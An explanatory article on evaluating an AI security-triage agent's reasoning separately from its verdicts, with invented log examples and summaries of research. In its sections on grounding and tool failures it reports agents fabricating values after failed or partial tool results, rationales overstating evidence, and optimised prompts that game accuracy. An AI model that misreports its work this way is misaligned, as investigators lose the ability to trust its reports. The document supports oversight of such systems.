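# How to evaluate the reasoning of an AI triage agent separately from its outcomes in a security operations centre

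## The triage agent and the record it leaves

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Detection software sends the SOC an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts are benign, so the SOC first sorts them, which is called triage. Many SOCs now give part of this job to a triage agent, an AI system that decides what happens to each alert. The agent is usually a language model with search tools. With each decision, it logs a written explanation, a list of things to examine next and a confidence score.

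An evaluator can judge a triage agent by its outcomes, meaning whether the alerts it closed were harmless and the ones it passed on were attacks. However, outcomes can take weeks to establish, and many never are. The evaluator can also examine the agent's reasoning separately, checking whether the facts it cites are in the data, whether it searched far enough and whether its stated reasons led to its decision. A reasoning audit is a review of this kind made without knowledge of the outcome.

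### How a SOC handles an alert

Most alerts start with a rule. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects logs from across the network and raises an alert when entries match a prewritten rule. Separate software on laptops and servers does the same for activity on each machine. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the security staff surveyed said that alerts from these machines trigger a response from their SOC, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users.

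A rule can only match a pattern, and harmless activity often matches it too. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, gives an example from a university SOC where researchers worked as entry-level analysts. An alert warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that puts database commands into a web request. It suggested that the commands had been disguised with a function called REVERSE, but the request was for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name.

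That SOC has the traditional two tiers. First-tier analysts, who are students there, claim alerts from a queue and read the basic details (addresses, times and type of event). They look up the reputation of any outside address or domain, write down what they found, and decide whether to close the alert or escalate it. Second-tier analysts work out what happened in the escalated alerts and choose a response. They have access to more internal systems and know the network better.

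An investigator routinely reviews the alerts that the agent escalates, but usually nobody reviews the ones it closes unless the SOC samples its closed alerts or a missed attack comes to light some other way. A wrong closure may therefore go unnoticed, while a wrong escalation wastes an investigator's time and then gets corrected.

The volume of alerts explains why SOCs accept this. IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) reports a survey of 250 professionals for Prophet Security, a company that sells AI for this work. Nearly three-quarters of their organisations receive more than 50 alerts a day, and an average investigation takes about 75 minutes. Investigating 50 alerts would therefore take more than 62 hours, or a full day's work for roughly eight analysts. On average, the organisations leave 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said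 that an uninvestigated alert had later become a material security incident. Prophet Security has an interest in these numbers, but even half the workload would be hard for most SOCs to handle.

### One alert, from input to log entry

The agent that Banstola and colleagues built for the university SOC works in a loop. The language model reads the alert and chooses a query, software runs the query and returns the result, and the model reads the result and chooses the next one. The researchers describe one real case in full. In November 2025 a detection system reported that an internal machine was communicating with an outside address, and that the traffic matched the signature of a known command-and-control server (a machine from which attackers direct the computers they have compromised). The agent went through six steps:

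1. It pulled the network logs for traffic between the two addresses.
2. It looked up the outside domain and address on VirusTotal, a service that pools the judgements of many security products. Of 95 products, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the address.
3. It searched a second set of logs for the internal address behind the traffic.
4. It used the records of address assignments to find which device held that internal address at the time.
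5. It looked up the device's owner in the staff directory.
6. It wrote a report. The machine was probably compromised, and the SOC should isolate it and block the outside domain and address.

An analyst then reviewed the report. When a triage agent works without that review, its decision, or verdict, takes effect directly. The agent can close the alert, escalate it to an investigator, or hold it because necessary context is missing.

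The log entry for a verdict may hold several other fields. The following record is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | Sign-in to a payroll clerk's account from a new country, 02:14 |
| Trace | Query 1, sign-in log, past 30 days: 41 sign-ins from Leeds, then one from Lisbon at 02:14. Query 2, travel calendar: no entry. Query 3, log of sign-in prompts on the clerk's phone: two refused, third approved at 02:15. Query 4, mailbox log: new rule at 02:21 that forwards mail to an outside address. |
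| Verdict | Escalate |
| Rationale | The account has no history of sign-ins from Portugal and the calendar shows no travel. Approval of the third prompt fits an attacker who sends requests until the user gives in. A forwarding rule appeared six minutes later. Account takeover is likely. |
| Confidence score | 91% |
| Focus points | (1) Phone the clerk and ask about the prompts. (2) List the messages that the rule has forwarded. (3) Search for other accounts with sign-ins from the same address. |

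The trace is the ordered record of the agent's queries, their results and the agent's intermediate steps. Software can log the queries and results as they happen, so a reviewer can rerun the queries and compare the results. The rationale is the model's written explanation of its verdict, in which it selects and interprets parts of the trace. In the university case, VirusTotal returned a count of 17 out of 95, and the model added the word "confirmed" when it described the domain as a command-and-control host in the agent's report.

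Focus points list what the next investigator should examine, in order. They matter most in an escalation, because the second tier spends its first minutes on them. A reader can treat the confidence score as a probability only after someone has tested its calibration. Scores are calibrated when verdicts given at 80% are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Without that test, a reader can't tell whether the 91% in the invented record means the verdict has about a 91% chance of being right.

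Many language models write out long reasoning before they answer, and this text may never reach the log. Depending on the product, the operator may see all of it, a summary, or nothing. This hidden reasoning differs from the trace because it is the model's own prose and may not mention any queries. It is also separate from the rationale, and the two may disagree. A rationale is faithful if it names the factors that determined the verdict, and a reviewer cannot establish that from the rationale alone.

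### How much SOCs let agents decide

Use of AI in SOCs is widespread, but how independently it acts varies a great deal. In June 2026 Crowley reported that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. In a poll of 534 security and IT leaders in Britain, Canada and the United States by the startup Strike48, 74% said they had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. Humans carry out the agent's actions or approve them first in 47% of teams, while 23% let agents act within set boundaries and 30% allow high or full autonomy.

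Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a similar result from another vendor's survey, a Dropzone AI poll in which 39% of respondents said they use AI for autonomous investigations. A substantial minority of SOCs probably let an agent close an alert with no human involved, but these figures are only a rough guide because both companies sell AI for SOCs and "autonomy" in their surveys can mean anything from looking up a domain to disconnecting a server.

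Matt Bromiley, an instructor at the SANS Institute, a security training body, told Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) that respondents to its AI survey are comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real. According to an executive at the vendor Exaforce in Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, teams that extend an agent's authority tend to do so by category of alert. They start by approving each recommendation, then let the agent act alone on the kinds of alert where it has a good record.

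It is less clear what counts as a good record. In the Strike48 poll, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, 57% of the leaders chose proven accuracy in their own environment as something they would need before trusting an agent with autonomy, and 53% chose a full audit trail of every action and the data behind it. A SOC can have the audit trail on the first day, but it has to wait for outcomes to prove accuracy.

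### Eyes on the Glass

Few SOCs publish their agents' logs, which contain details of their networks and staff. In 2026 Teheran, a security architect with 15 years in the field, started a public research journal called Eyes on the Glass. It contains records from an experiment in which an agent called TORA triages alerts and a second agent, VERA, investigates the ones that TORA escalates. Both run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

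The alerts are synthetic and generated by a script. Eyes on the Glass' *Phase 1* explains that this lets Teheran build an alert to call for a particular verdict and then compare TORA's verdict with the intended one. Each alert comes with context attached, including how critical the machine is, whether it belongs to a production or a test environment, who was using it, how many threat-intelligence sources have a record of the domain, and whether an existing rule marks this kind of alert as noise. TORA's first version made no queries of its own. Eyes on the Glass' *My Approach to Agentic AI Implementation* explains that it used a single prompt and a single call to the model for each alert, and that search tools came later.

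TORA's output has four written steps: how severe the alert is, whether it could be a false positive, whether the context is sufficient, and how the verdict follows. The journal calls these steps a reasoning trace, but they are really a longer rationale, because the model wrote them in the same response as the verdict without running queries to support them. In VERA's first run, by contrast, the model wrote about 13,000 characters of reasoning before each answer, according to Eyes on the Glass' *TORA Escalated. VERA Investigated*. This used up the space allowed for the response and cut off the structured output meant for the log.

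Eyes on the Glass' *TORA Week in Review* (2026) summarises TORA's first shift of 25 alerts and gives examples of all three verdicts. The closed alerts were for lookups of fake login and document-signing domains from development workstations. The domains no longer resolved to any address, the intelligence on them was months old, and valid rules already marked such alerts as noise. One escalated alert was for a lookup of secure-vault-exfil.com by a backup account on a database server, where 55 of 60 sources rated the domain malicious and linked it to ransomware. TORA's first focus point was to check whether the server had then connected to the address, since a lookup alone does not show that any data moved. The only alert TORA held came from a machine with no recorded name, owner or purpose, which had looked up a domain that 8 of 60 sources rated malicious. TORA held it at 42% confidence and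 named the missing fields.

According to Eyes on the Glass' *The Escalation Chain*, an escalation gives VERA a case summary, a specific hypothesis that the investigation can refute, ordered priorities, the suspicious domains and addresses, and the context that TORA had. VERA does not receive closed alerts.

Teheran had designed 13 of the 25 alerts to be escalated, 8 to be closed and 4 to be held. Eyes on the Glass' *How Do You Evaluate an Agent's Reasoning, Not Just Its Outcomes?* reports that TORA escalated 16, closed 8 and held 1. Its verdicts matched the design in 22 cases. TORA escalated the other three, which were meant to be held, because two rules in its prompt conflicted. Eyes on the Glass later documented the conflict in *Shift 1*.

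This is one builder's small experiment on generated data, so 22 out of 25 is not a reliable estimate of how often an agent in a working SOC would be right. The experiment is useful because readers can inspect the records. Eyes on the Glass' *TORA* also publishes the prompt that the agent ran on for its first two shifts.

Teheran reviewed the first shift on 27 March 2026, the day TORA's summary appeared. VERA's findings, the reference for the escalated cases, were not yet back. Teheran had the rationales, the focus points and the scores, but could not tell from them whether the reasoning behind an escalation at 91% confidence was "actually sound, or just confidently wrong". No findings were coming for the eight closed alerts. Teheran could at least compare all 25 verdicts with the intended ones, because the alerts came from a script. A reviewer in a live SOC has no intended verdicts to compare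 against, and has only the record on the day of the review.

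## Why a correct verdict does not show that the reasoning was sound

A verdict is correct when it matches the outcome. Reasoning is sound when the facts are accurate, the search was adequate and the verdict follows from the evidence. Either can occur without the other. The table shows the four combinations, using invented variations on the payroll clerk's sign-in from Lisbon.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
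|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | The agent finds the refused prompts and the forwarding rule, and escalates. An attacker had taken over the account. | The agent finds the same evidence and escalates. The clerk was on an unrecorded trip, had refused two prompts by mistake and was forwarding mail to a private address. |
| **Unsound reasoning** | The agent escalates because the Lisbon address is "on a threat list", but it never checked a list. An attacker had taken over the account. | The agent closes the alert because it mistakes a colleague's trip to Lisbon for the clerk's. An attacker had taken over the account. |

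An evaluator who looks only at outcomes would pass both agents in the left-hand column and fail both in the right-hand one.

Bad reasoning is easiest to miss when an agent closes an alert, because most alerts are benign and closing a benign alert is correct almost regardless of the reason. Suppose an agent had closed the university SOC's alert about the file named "Reverse(1)" because it recognised the sender's address. The verdict would have been right, but the agent would also have closed an alert about a real SQL injection from that address.

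### Right answers from bad reasoning

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways for a model to get the right answer without sound reasoning: memorisation, spurious correlation, and errors that happen to cancel out. A triage agent might remember a malicious domain from its training data and never look it up. It might treat any machine with "dev" in its name as harmless, or misread two timestamps in ways that leave the verdict unchanged.

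Flawed reasoning is more likely to produce a correct verdict when there are few possible answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models asked to choose the better of two responses and explain why often chose correctly but gave a flawed explanation. This was very rare in mathematics, where there are so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom leads to the right one. Triage is much more like the choice between two responses, because an agent that chose at random between closing and escalating an alert would be right half the time.

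*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three small models and found that 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model, came with flawed reasoning. The average was 55% even on school mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the other paper, where such cases were almost absent. These percentages are a poor guide to a current triage agent because the models were much weaker than those SOCs now use, and the count depends on where the researchers set the pass mark for reasoning.

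### When escalating a benign alert is the right decision

Suppose that a missed attack costs 100,000, an investigation costs 500, and an investigation always stops the attack. If the chance of an attack is *p*, closing the alert costs *p* × 100,000 on average and escalating it costs 500. Escalation pays when

*p* × 100,000 > 500, or *p* > 0.5%.

When an alert has a 2% chance of being an attack, closing it costs 2,000 on average, four times as much as escalating it. The agent should therefore escalate, even though 98 in 100 such alerts will be benign.

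Accuracy gives the opposite ranking. Over 1,000 of these alerts, an agent that closes everything is right 980 times but misses 20 attacks, which cost 2,000,000 in total. An agent that escalates everything is right only 20 times but costs 500,000.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If investigators recognise only half of the attacks escalated to them, it doubles to 1%. If they are fully booked, each new escalation displaces another investigation and so costs more than 500. A reviewer needs at least rough figures for the SOC before calling an escalation unsound.

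Analysts may accept more risk than this example allows. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage system that the security company CrowdStrike trained on alerts from Windows machines. The researchers worked with analysts who were comfortable with automatic closure if 98% of the closed alerts were benign, which leaves up to 2% malicious. At 500 per investigation, closing alerts at that average risk makes sense only if a missed attack costs less than 25,000. That may be realistic where other defences would stop many of the attacks, but a SOC should check whether it holds before adopting the 98% figure.

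### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people can judge a decision separately from its result. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, although 8% of patients die from the operation. The students knew these odds and had been told to rate the quality of the thinking. On average, they gave the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but their ratings were also higher when the outcome was good.

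A case from the second experiment is closer to triage. A woman had a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance was at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. A positive result would have raised the chance of cancer to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. Since that was too low for treatment, the physician was right to skip the X-ray. On a scale from −30 to 30, the 41 students rated this decision −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she turned out to have cancer. A reviewer who knows that a closed alert was an attack may similarly blame the agent for skipping a query that could not have changed its verdict.

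Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating from memory. The average rating of the physician's decision was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. Most participants thought that outcomes should count, so part of the gap may reflect that belief rather than a lapse in judgement. But even among the 44 who thought outcomes should not count, the average rating was 0.75 points lower after a failure.

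Experts show the same bias in their own field. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one.

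Neither experiment shows how people rate care when they don't know the result. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024), a study of 191 Dutch physicians, included a group who were told no outcome. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% of that group rated the care adequate, compared with 88% of those told of a good outcome and 44% of those told of a bad one. In a chest-pain case that the researchers had chosen as an example of poor care, 8% rated it adequate without an outcome and 24% after a good one. In a headache case with excellent care, the outcome made no difference to the ratings.

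The chest-pain result matters for closed alerts. Most of these alerts are benign, so a reviewer who sees the outcomes will mostly see good ones and may judge careless closures too leniently.

Knowing an outcome also makes it seem more predictable, an effect called hindsight bias. Plaum and colleagues asked physicians how likely a bad outcome had been in the abdominal-pain case. Those told that one had occurred said 32% on average, compared with 15% for those not told the outcome. A reviewer who makes the same mistake about a triage alert will place the probability of an attack further above the cost threshold than the evidence at the time justified.

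### Keeping outcomes from reviewers

Reviewers should therefore not see outcomes when they judge the reasoning. PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, gives the same rule for reviews of diagnostic errors and recommends that an independent panel carry out a structured assessment of the care.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be useful evidence in two situations. First, if the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, a bad result may be a sign that there was some warning. A complete trace mostly removes this reason, because the reviewer can read what the agent read. Second, outcomes can correct people's estimates of the odds in a series of similar decisions. A SOC needs outcomes to learn, for example, that 2% of a certain kind of alert are attacks, but it can give reviewers that rate without telling them how any particular alert turned out.

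Reviewers may still be able to infer the outcome after the SOC deletes it from the record. If the SOC sends them only closed alerts that later proved to be attacks, they can guess the outcome from having received the case, so the SOC should mix in ordinary closed alerts. Reputation services also change their ratings as new reports arrive, so a reviewer who looks up a domain a month later may learn something the agent could not have known. The reviewer should instead use the lookup results saved in the trace.

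A language model reviewing reasoning may have a similar bias even when nobody tells it the outcome, because it can work out its own answer and then approve any reasoning that reaches it. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to grade mathematics solutions that had valid answers but deliberately damaged reasoning, for instance with the steps shuffled or an essential one deleted. All nine could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but GPT 5 marked down only 51.6% of the damaged solutions, and the best grader, Claude Fable 5, marked down 83.4%. In further tests on models whose internals they could access, the researchers found that replacing the internal representation of the valid answer with that of an invalid one often reversed the model's grade, which suggests that the answer influenced the judgement. A model that agrees with a triage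 agent's verdict may be too generous to the agent's rationale for the same reason.

### What CrowdStrike gained and lost by scoring the reasoning

Developers also use evaluation scores to improve an agent, so a score that doesn't measure reasoning can still change how the agent reasons. Khanna and colleagues used an automated search to write the prompt for their triage model. A second language model read records of earlier runs and suggested changes, and the search favoured the prompts with the best scores. The team's hand-written prompt had an accuracy of 62.0% on the validation data. With accuracy as the only target, the search found a prompt that reached 87.5%, but its instructions had become rigid numeric thresholds. One rule was to call an alert benign if its prevalence, a measure of how common the activity is, was 70 or more.

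The team then added a score for reasoning quality. A language model rated each candidate prompt from 0 to 1 on five points: whether it combined several fields of the alert, avoided rigid thresholds, encouraged reasoning, covered the available fields, and seemed likely to work on new cases. The search multiplied the prompt's accuracy by the lowest of the five ratings. For example, using invented ratings, a prompt with 87.5% accuracy and a lowest rating of 0.5 would score 0.44, while a prompt with 72% accuracy and a lowest rating of 0.7 would score higher, at 0.50. This search produced a prompt with 72.0% accuracy.

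Errors rose from 125 to 280 per 1,000 alerts. In return, the team wanted explanations that analysts could use, fewer brittle rules, and a better basis for the separate model that estimates confidence. These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the increase in errors. The paper's comparisons on later alerts all start from the 72.0% prompt, so they don't show whether the threshold rules would have failed on those alerts. The 72.0% prompt dropped to 66.1%.

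A numeric threshold can be a good reason for closing an alert if someone has tested it. The prevalence threshold is weak because attackers often use programs that come with Windows, such as PowerShell, which are common on every network. The rule could close those alerts every time, and average accuracy would hardly change if such attacks were rare in the data. A reviewer can spot this weakness by reading the rule, whereas outcomes would reveal it only after an attack had got through.

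The labels behind the 87.5% were analysts' verdicts, so a prompt could also score well by copying the analysts' habits, including any tendency to trust common programs.

Accuracy recovered with further training, reaching 87.7% on the validation data and 82.6% on later alerts. However, the last stage of training rewarded only a correct label in the right format, so the final accuracy is weak evidence of whether the reasoning stayed as good as the team had wanted.

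### When outcomes are the better measure

Scoring the reasoning can reward an agent for writing well. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters trained on mathematics problems with different rewards. When the reward depended only on the individual steps, the model often wrote solutions that looked plausible line by line but contradicted themselves. Giving the final answer a 10% share of the reward led to fewer serious errors. The model was very small, but developers who tune a larger agent on reviewers' marks could run into the same problem.

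Psychologists have studied a similar choice in how to hold people accountable. Under process accountability, people have to justify how they made a decision, while under outcome accountability they answer only for the result. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock review experiments that favour process accountability but also find blind spots in that research.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no clear overall difference between the two kinds of accountability. Outcome accountability led to better performance on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability led to better performance on simple tasks, by about one standard deviation. The difference between task types is tentative because results varied widely and only three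 experiments used simple tasks.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability improved judgement on simple tasks but lost its advantage on complex ones where the clues had to be read together. Triage often requires reading clues together. For example, a refused sign-in prompt means little by itself, but much more when an approval and a new forwarding rule follow.

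In the largest of the nine experiments, a forecasting tournament, 422 participants answered questions about world events for ten months and learned the results as they came in. Those judged on accuracy became more accurate than those judged on their reasoning. Those judged on reasoning wrote explanations that persuaded more readers to change their forecasts, but those changes improved accuracy no more than the others did. A SOC that rewards convincing rationales may likewise get more convincing rationales without getting better verdicts.

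Feedback on some alerts comes as quickly as it did in the tournament. An employee can often confirm within an hour whether a sign-in was genuine, and opening an attachment on a test machine can show within minutes what it does. After several hundred such cases, luck has largely averaged out, so the total cost of missed attacks and investigations is a better measure of the agent than a reviewer's opinion of its rationales.

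For rare and serious attacks, a SOC is more like an intelligence agency. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, recall that US agencies were blamed for failing to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for reporting weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. An agency that corrected only for its latest failure would swing between missed threats and false alarms. A SOC that receives 50 alerts a day would see a type of attack that occurs once in 10,000 alerts about every 200 days. It would take years to collect enough outcomes to measure how well the agent handles such an attack, but a reviewer can read how the agent reasons about similar alerts now.

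## Checking the stated facts against the log data

A reviewer first checks whether the facts in a rationale match the data the agent retrieved. A claim is grounded if a specific entry in that data supports it. The check needs only the rationale and the trace, so the reviewer can do it on the day of the verdict, for both closed and escalated alerts.

### Splitting a rationale into claims

A sentence often makes several claims, some of which may be wrong, so the reviewer first splits the rationale into single claims. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a paper on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, gives workable rules for this. Each claim must be checkable on its own. A sentence joined by "and" becomes two claims if one half could be true and the other false. The claims must keep the original dates, quantities, names and negations, and add no new information.

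The reviewer then finds the trace entry that should support each claim and gives the claim one of three marks, which closely follow the paper's own:

- **Supported:** the entry establishes the whole claim, for the same machine or account, the same value and the same period.
- **Contradicted:** the entry shows an incompatible value, or the opposite.
- **Absent:** nothing in the trace settles the claim either way.

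A claim that is absent from the log data may still be true, because the model may have guessed correctly or reproduced a fact from its training data. But it is not grounded, so an investigator should not rely on it.

Language models can do the splitting with few serious errors. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of the 120 automatically split passages inspected. None of the 120 had lost or invented a claim, but in five the meaning had shifted slightly. Small shifts may matter more in triage, where "tried to connect" and "connected" describe different events.

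The reviewer does not mark conclusions such as "account takeover is likely", because no log entry can settle them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows why the reviewer should separate conclusions from facts. A model correctly reported seven successful logins to one mail account from one internal address within three minutes, but it wrongly inferred that a script was at work and proposed to escalate. A second model, which saw the evidence but not the first model's private reasoning, objected that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same record. The alert was benign.

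### A worked example

Suppose that the agent had closed the alert about the payroll clerk's sign-in from Lisbon and logged this invented rationale:

> The clerk signed in from Lisbon twice in the past month, and the travel calendar shows a trip this week. The clerk approved the sign-in prompt at 02:15. The address is not on any threat list, and no new mailbox rule followed the sign-in. The activity is probably legitimate.

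The last sentence is a conclusion. The rest contains five claims.

| Claim | What the trace contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk signed in from Lisbon twice in the past month | Sign-in log, past 30 days: 41 sign-ins from Leeds, then the one from Lisbon that raised the alert | Contradicted |
| The travel calendar shows a trip this week | Calendar query: timed out | Absent |
| The clerk approved the prompt at 02:15 | Prompt log: two prompts refused, third approved at 02:15 | Supported |
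| No threat list names the address | No lookup of the address | Absent |
| No new mailbox rule followed the sign-in | Mailbox log, 02:14 to 02:20: no entries | Absent |

The mailbox claim is the easiest to mark wrongly. The agent searched and found nothing, but it searched only six minutes of the log. That supports "no new rule by 02:20", which is narrower than the claim in the rationale and would still be true in the original version of this example, where the forwarding rule appeared at 02:21.

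Even the supported claim is misleading, since it leaves out the two refusals. Checking the claims one by one won't reveal an omission, so the reviewer should also go through the trace and list any important entry that the rationale doesn't mention.

A single percentage of supported claims is a poor summary, because an agent could raise it by restating the time and address from the alert. A count of the contradicted and absent claims is more useful, along with a note of which ones the verdict depends on. *EvoTrustRAG* counts an answer as faulty if even one claim lacks support, which is probably too strict for triage, where getting a laptop's model wrong may not matter. Here the closure depends heavily on a history of Lisbon sign-ins that the log contradicts.

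### Failed, empty and misleading results

The mailbox query ran and found no match, which is evidence about those six minutes. The calendar query also returned nothing, but that was because it failed, so it provides no evidence about the clerk's travel.

A trace should make this difference explicit. In the triage system that Tsegai and colleagues built, each entry has a type: a failed call, an empty retrieval or a retrieval with records. Ordinary software writes these entries, so the language model has no chance to describe a timeout as a clean result. (Whether an empty search is a good enough reason to close an alert depends on how far the agent searched, which is a separate check.)

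Models are fairly honest about tool failures that are flagged as errors. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools that never returned a usable value. An answer counted as dishonest if it asserted a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding one. Under the standard prompt, no answers were dishonest when the tool returned an error, but 45.3% were when it returned a status of "ok" with the value blacked out.

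Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke the tools of four agents, including ones built on DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents stated wrong or unsupported values in 15.3% of runs when the system denied them access, but in 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data. Reviewers should therefore be most suspicious of queries that appear to have succeeded.

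An empty result can also conceal a failure. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested commercial data services in *SilentProbe*. Their search for people with the job title "vp" returned 28,417 results. The same search for "vice_president" returned no results and no error, because the service didn't recognise the term. In another search, they wrote a range of company sizes in the wrong format. The service ignored the range and returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no range. The researchers work for a company that sells access to such services, but these calls are easy to repeat.

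The same thing could happen in a SOC if an agent searched for "payroll-07" in a log that stores the machine's full network name. A reviewer can test a suspicious result of zero by running the same query with a value known to be in the log. To test a filter, the reviewer can remove it and compare the counts. If the counts match, either the filter did nothing or every record satisfied it.

Builders can prevent many of these errors by listing the permitted values in the tool's machine-readable definition. When Li and colleagues sent malformed values to services from 27 vendors, all 111 calls that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error. Of the 61 calls that broke a rule stated only in the written description, 44 failed without producing an error.

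### What a program can check

Elastic, which sells a SIEM platform, described in 2026 how it compares language models as SOC agents. It simulates an intrusion on a test system and gives each model the same 21 tasks and the same tools. It records every tool call, with its parameters and result, and hides the models' names from the graders.

One task is to look up a file on VirusTotal by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. The hash belongs to a harmless test file that antivirus products flag by design, so the right answer never changes. In the trace Elastic published, the model looked up the file, found that 65 products flagged it, and reported that number in its answer. Elastic found that some models gave a verdict without looking up the file. An answer given without the required tool calls can score at most 6 out of 10, however plausible it is.

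Six out of 10 is still a high score for a guess. The account also omits how often models invented verdicts, and Elastic has a commercial interest in showing that its platform suits AI agents. But the rule doesn't depend on Elastic's results, and any SOC with complete traces can apply it.

A program can enforce a rule like this because it only has to look for the call. It can also check that a cited entry exists and that the query behind it succeeded. It can then compare addresses, hashes, times and counts with the log, and recalculate totals and intervals.

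These checks catch errors that a human reader easily misses. In Eyes on the Glass' *VERA Investigation Report* (2026), VERA describes malware on a finance workstation communicating with a server at 34.87.183.234. A paragraph later, it gives the same server's address as 34.87.183.254. An investigator who copied the wrong address into a firewall would leave the attacker's connection open. Software that compared both addresses with the network log would find the mistake at once.

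Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that checks answers in this way. A program extracts the main values from an agent's answer and sends the answer back if none of them appears in any tool result. It also recalculates totals from the retrieved rows. After these checks, a language model judges whether the answer addresses the question. Together with supervision during the run, the monitor cut fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. An early version only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones.

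Matching values is a crude test. *AgentLTL* (2026), a paper on checking the traces of AI agents, states that its matching shows only that the agent read a file containing some of the answer's words. The number 17 in a rationale could match an unrelated port number or date. The program should compare the value with the field that the claim is about.

A reviewer, human or model, has to judge whether the data supports the wording of a rationale. In the university SOC agent's report, for example, the data supported the VirusTotal count but not the word "confirmed". The reviewer also has to decide whether "the server" in a rationale is the machine in the log entry, and whether a paraphrase has changed the meaning.

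Language models can make these judgements very accurately when the log is complete and the claims are simple. *QUACK* (2026) checked what AI agents said during a game where players question and accuse one another. Its software extracted 220 of the 223 claims in a sample of statements. A human agreed with both the extraction and the verdict for 199 of 200 claims in a separate sample. A SOC should expect more errors, because the game's log recorded every player's position at every moment and there were only five kinds of claim.

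Citations make the check faster but can't replace it. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) reports that a system for triaging money-laundering alerts scored 0.98 for citation validity but 0.88 for whether the evidence supported the text. A program that only confirmed that the cited entries exist would miss cases where they don't support the text.

Comparing an agent's statements with the trace also can't reveal data that is missing from the trace. One of Kaynar and colleagues' agents reported total revenue of 32,000 when the correct figure was 48,750, because the tool had returned only half the rows. Recalculating the total from those rows gives the same wrong figure. On runs with partial data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the program checks alone did not reduce it.

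### Real evidence, lost attacks

An agent can also have the right data, cite it accurately and still misjudge it. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured the effects this can have in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The company has 200 staff, 343 devices and 35 kinds of log. Attacks occur among legitimate work that resembles them, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during an incident. The simulation labels every event that belongs to an attack, so Canale could follow each attack from the logs to the analysts' queue.

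Over a day and a half, detection software combined suspicious signals into 114 alerts, which covered 39 of the 73 attack cases in that period. For each alert, a language model read up to 25 of the underlying events, with background on the people and machines involved. It returned a verdict, a confidence score and the IDs of the events it relied on. A benign verdict with a confidence of 0.7 or more closed the alert.

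The models cited only events that were in the evidence. They removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed many attacks.

| Triage | False alarms per day | Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | Detected attack cases left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | n/a | n/a |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 (31%) |

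The last two columns differ because one attack can raise several alerts, and analysts can still find it if one of them stays open.

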